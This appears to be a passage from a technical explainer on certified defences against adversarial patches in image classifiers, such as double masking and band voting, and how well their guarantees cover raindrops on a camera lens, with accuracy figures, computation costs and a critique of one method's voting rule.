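
Double masking is clearly more accurate with a similar amount of computation, and its clean accuracy with ViT-B is less than a percentage point below the undefended network's 84.8 per cent. It took 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 16.7 for the undefended network. That is equivalent to about 40 runs of the network, so most clean images need only the first round. Rain would probably cause more disagreements and so trigger the second round more often. Certifying an image with 666 runs would take about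 11 seconds.

Using fewer masks saves time but requires bigger ones. With four masks, each is 128 pixels wide, and a pair can hide 57 per cent of the image. *PatchCURE* (2023) can mask the features partway through a network, so only the later layers have to run again for each mask.

Certified accuracy falls as the patch covered by the certificate grows. With 36 masks, Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1 per cent of the images for patches of 64 × 64 pixels and 20.5 per cent for patches of 112 × 112 pixels, a quarter of the image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) proves the weaker guarantee that the correct class stays among the k highest-scoring ones. It reports certifying 29.9 to 57.3 per cent of the images for patches 96 pixels wide, presumably depending on k.

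Whether an image receives a certificate also depends on the object in it. Xiang and colleagues found higher certified accuracy for larger objects, since a patch can hide a small object completely. All test images of hamsters received a certificate, but only 4 per cent of the images of the Appenzeller, a dog breed, did. Like the Walker hound in the experiments with simulated drops, the Appenzeller has many similar breeds among the ImageNet classes.

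### Training for masks

Networks trained without masked images can lose most of their certificates. Xiang and colleagues put two blank squares of 128 × 128 pixels in each training image. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 41.6 to 53.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and from 59.4 to 62.1 per cent for ViT-B. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ResNet's certified accuracy from 39.4 to 78.8 per cent.

The effect was even larger in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), which tested double masking on 2,000 German road signs with patches covering 2.4 per cent of the image. With normal training, double masking certified 1.7 per cent of the signs for one convolutional network and 4.8 per cent for ResNet-50. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Without this training,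 double masking made the networks slightly less accurate on signs with malicious patches, because they misclassified the masked images.

Training can't make every sign certifiable, because one mask may hide the only digit that distinguishes two signs. A smaller mask might leave part of the digit visible, but hiding the same occluder would then take more masks.

### A higher claim for 2025

*PatchCleanser* remains a standard for comparison, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls it the best certified defence for classifiers that give one label. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims a large improvement. It reports 75.5 per cent certified accuracy and 84.5 per cent clean accuracy with ViT-B on ImageNet, for a patch covering 2 per cent of the image.

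The method needs only one round of masking, with the masks arranged so that exactly six of them hide each possible patch. If the labels disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the program outputs that class, because the classifier should give the correct label under all six masks that hide the patch.

But the four published theorems cover only how many masks are needed to hide each patch, and the voting rule as described can fail. Suppose the six masks over a drop give "bus", six of the others give "lorry", and the rest give "bus". "Lorry" then appears exactly six times, so the program outputs it, even though the classifier was correct under every mask on the clean image. Until a proof rules this out for every possible patch, 62.1 per cent is the better-supported figure.

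The single round may not be faster either. For a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks in these experiments, Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 runs needed to check every pair in *PatchCleanser*.

### Which drops a certificate covers

Both kinds of proof cover translucent drops, because they hold for any values of the covered pixels, including a blend of blurred scenery and background. The drop can have any outline, as long as all of it, including its blurred rim, fits inside the permitted square. A cluster of small drops inside one such square counts as a single occluder.

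A certificate from voting over vertical bands depends only on the occluder's width, so one for 32 pixels holds for any changes within a strip 32 pixels wide and as tall as the image. That includes a trickle of water running down the lens, or any number of drops directly above one another. Double masking with square masks doesn't cover such a trickle, but it can use masks of other shapes. Xiang and colleagues found six rectangular mask shapes that together can hide any rectangle covering up to 1 per cent of the image, from 1 × 224 pixels to 22 × 22. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy fell from 68.2 per cent for square patches to 49.8 per cent for all such rectangles.

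A certificate for occlusions up to 32 pixels wide doesn't cover a drop 40 pixels wide, so the tester has to choose the size limit cautiously. The certificate also doesn't cover changes the drop causes elsewhere in the image. If a bright drop makes the camera shorten its exposure, every pixel changes and the proof no longer applies.

### From one patch to many drops

Ordinary rain leaves drops all over the lens. In band voting, a drop 20 pixels wide touches up to 38 bands of width 19. Three drops far enough apart touch 114 bands, so the winning class would need a lead of more than 228 votes, but only 224 votes are cast. The method can therefore certify at most two such drops in arbitrary positions. Six such drops can touch every band, as can 12 specks one pixel wide.

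Levine and Feizi also describe voting over square blocks, which in principle suits scattered drops better. A drop of width m touches (m + s − 1)² blocks of width s. With blocks of 10 × 10 pixels, 20 drops of width 20 touch at most 20 × 29² = 16,820 of the 50,176 blocks. A lead of more than 33,640 votes, or 67 per cent of the total, would therefore guarantee a certificate. But the classifier would have to recognise most objects from almost any fragment of 10 × 10 pixels, which is hardly possible with 1,000 classes.

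To handle K separate patches with double masking, Xiang and colleagues use every combination of K masks in place of each single mask. Certification must then check every combination of up to 2K masks. The table applies this to the 36 masks for a 32-pixel patch, at 16.7 milliseconds per run.

| Patches | Masks per combination, at most | Combinations to check | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 666 | 11 seconds |
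| 2 | 4 | 66,711 | 19 minutes |
| 3 | 6 | about 2.4 million | 11 hours |

With 20 patches, the limit of 40 masks exceeds the number of masks in the set. One combination therefore hides the entire image. The classifier always gives this blank image the same label, so at most one class could receive certificates.

Smaller masks avoid blanking out the image but create too many combinations to check. Masks no bigger than a 20-pixel drop have 42,025 possible positions. Forty of them hide at most 32 per cent of the image, but there are about 10¹³⁷ ways to choose their positions.

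Even two patches reduce certified accuracy considerably. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8 per cent of 500 ImageNet pictures against two patches that each covered 1 per cent of the image, compared with 63.2 per cent against one patch covering 2 per cent. The total area is the same, so the loss comes from having to allow for two separate positions.

An older result from Levine and Feizi covers changed pixels scattered anywhere in the image. Their classifier labels a CIFAR-10 image by a vote over many random samples of 25 pixels each. They certified 13.3 per cent of the images against changes to any 25 pixels, compared with 57.6 per cent for band voting against a single 5 × 5 patch. The certificate for scattered pixels also holds only with 95 per cent confidence, because the program can't try every possible sample.

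The figure is low because a sample of 25 pixels from 1,024 has about a 46 per cent chance of including at least one changed pixel. The correct class therefore needs more than 96 per cent of the votes to guarantee a majority. With samples of 50 pixels, the chance rises to 72 per cent, so no certificate is possible, which agrees with the published certified accuracy of zero.

Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, tested a defence that filters out suspicious areas before band voting. They tested it against several patches but did not prove a guarantee for that case. With four malicious patches, each covering 1 per cent of the image, its accuracy on ImageNet was 46.3 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent on clean images. The patches were always in the four corners, an unusually easy arrangement for vertical bands. The left and right edges count as neighbours, so all four patches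 lie within one strip about 46 pixels wide and touch only 64 bands. Four drops spread across the image could touch more than twice as many bands.

### Warnings instead of corrected labels

A system that may withhold its answer can have a simpler certificate. Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each of the 36 single masks, and the system gives a label only when all 36 predictions agree. If a permitted occluder then appears in the image, the classifier still predicts the correct label under the mask that hides it. The system therefore either gives that label or issues a warning, and the proof takes 36 runs of the classifier instead of 666.

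Xiang and colleagues compared double masking with Minority Reports, an earlier method that uses masks to detect patches. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3 per cent of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, but at that setting its clean accuracy was lower than that of double masking. An attacker could force this kind of system to issue warnings all the time. A wet lens might also trigger so many warnings that the system rarely gives a label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) also tests certified detection with different configurations of patches that together cover 1 per cent of the image, which is much less than the area of 20 large drops.

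### Stricter than a raindrop requires

A proof that allows any content must also hold for patterns no drop could produce, such as a small, sharp picture of another object. Xiang and colleagues searched for harmful patterns on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A single patch lowered the accuracy of an undefended ViT to 1.7 per cent, and a longer search over ten positions lowered it to zero. When Guesmi and colleagues searched for harmful positions for ten simulated drops, VGG-19 still labelled 72 per cent of the images correctly. The networks and searches differ, but the gap suggests that being free to choose the content makes an attack much more harmful.

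To protect against an occluder covering 2 per cent of the image, masking also requires the classifier to give the correct label when two masks together hide up to 16 per cent of it. An image can fail this test even if no occluder of the permitted size would change its label. With double masking, 69.9 per cent of the 1,000 pictures were still correctly labelled after the longer search, and 63.6 per cent had certificates. About 6 per cent of the pictures therefore had neither a certificate nor a known harmful patch.

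Drops blur the scene and often let part of it through. A proof for drops alone could use this remaining detail, but the masking proofs can't, because they include no description of what a drop looks like.
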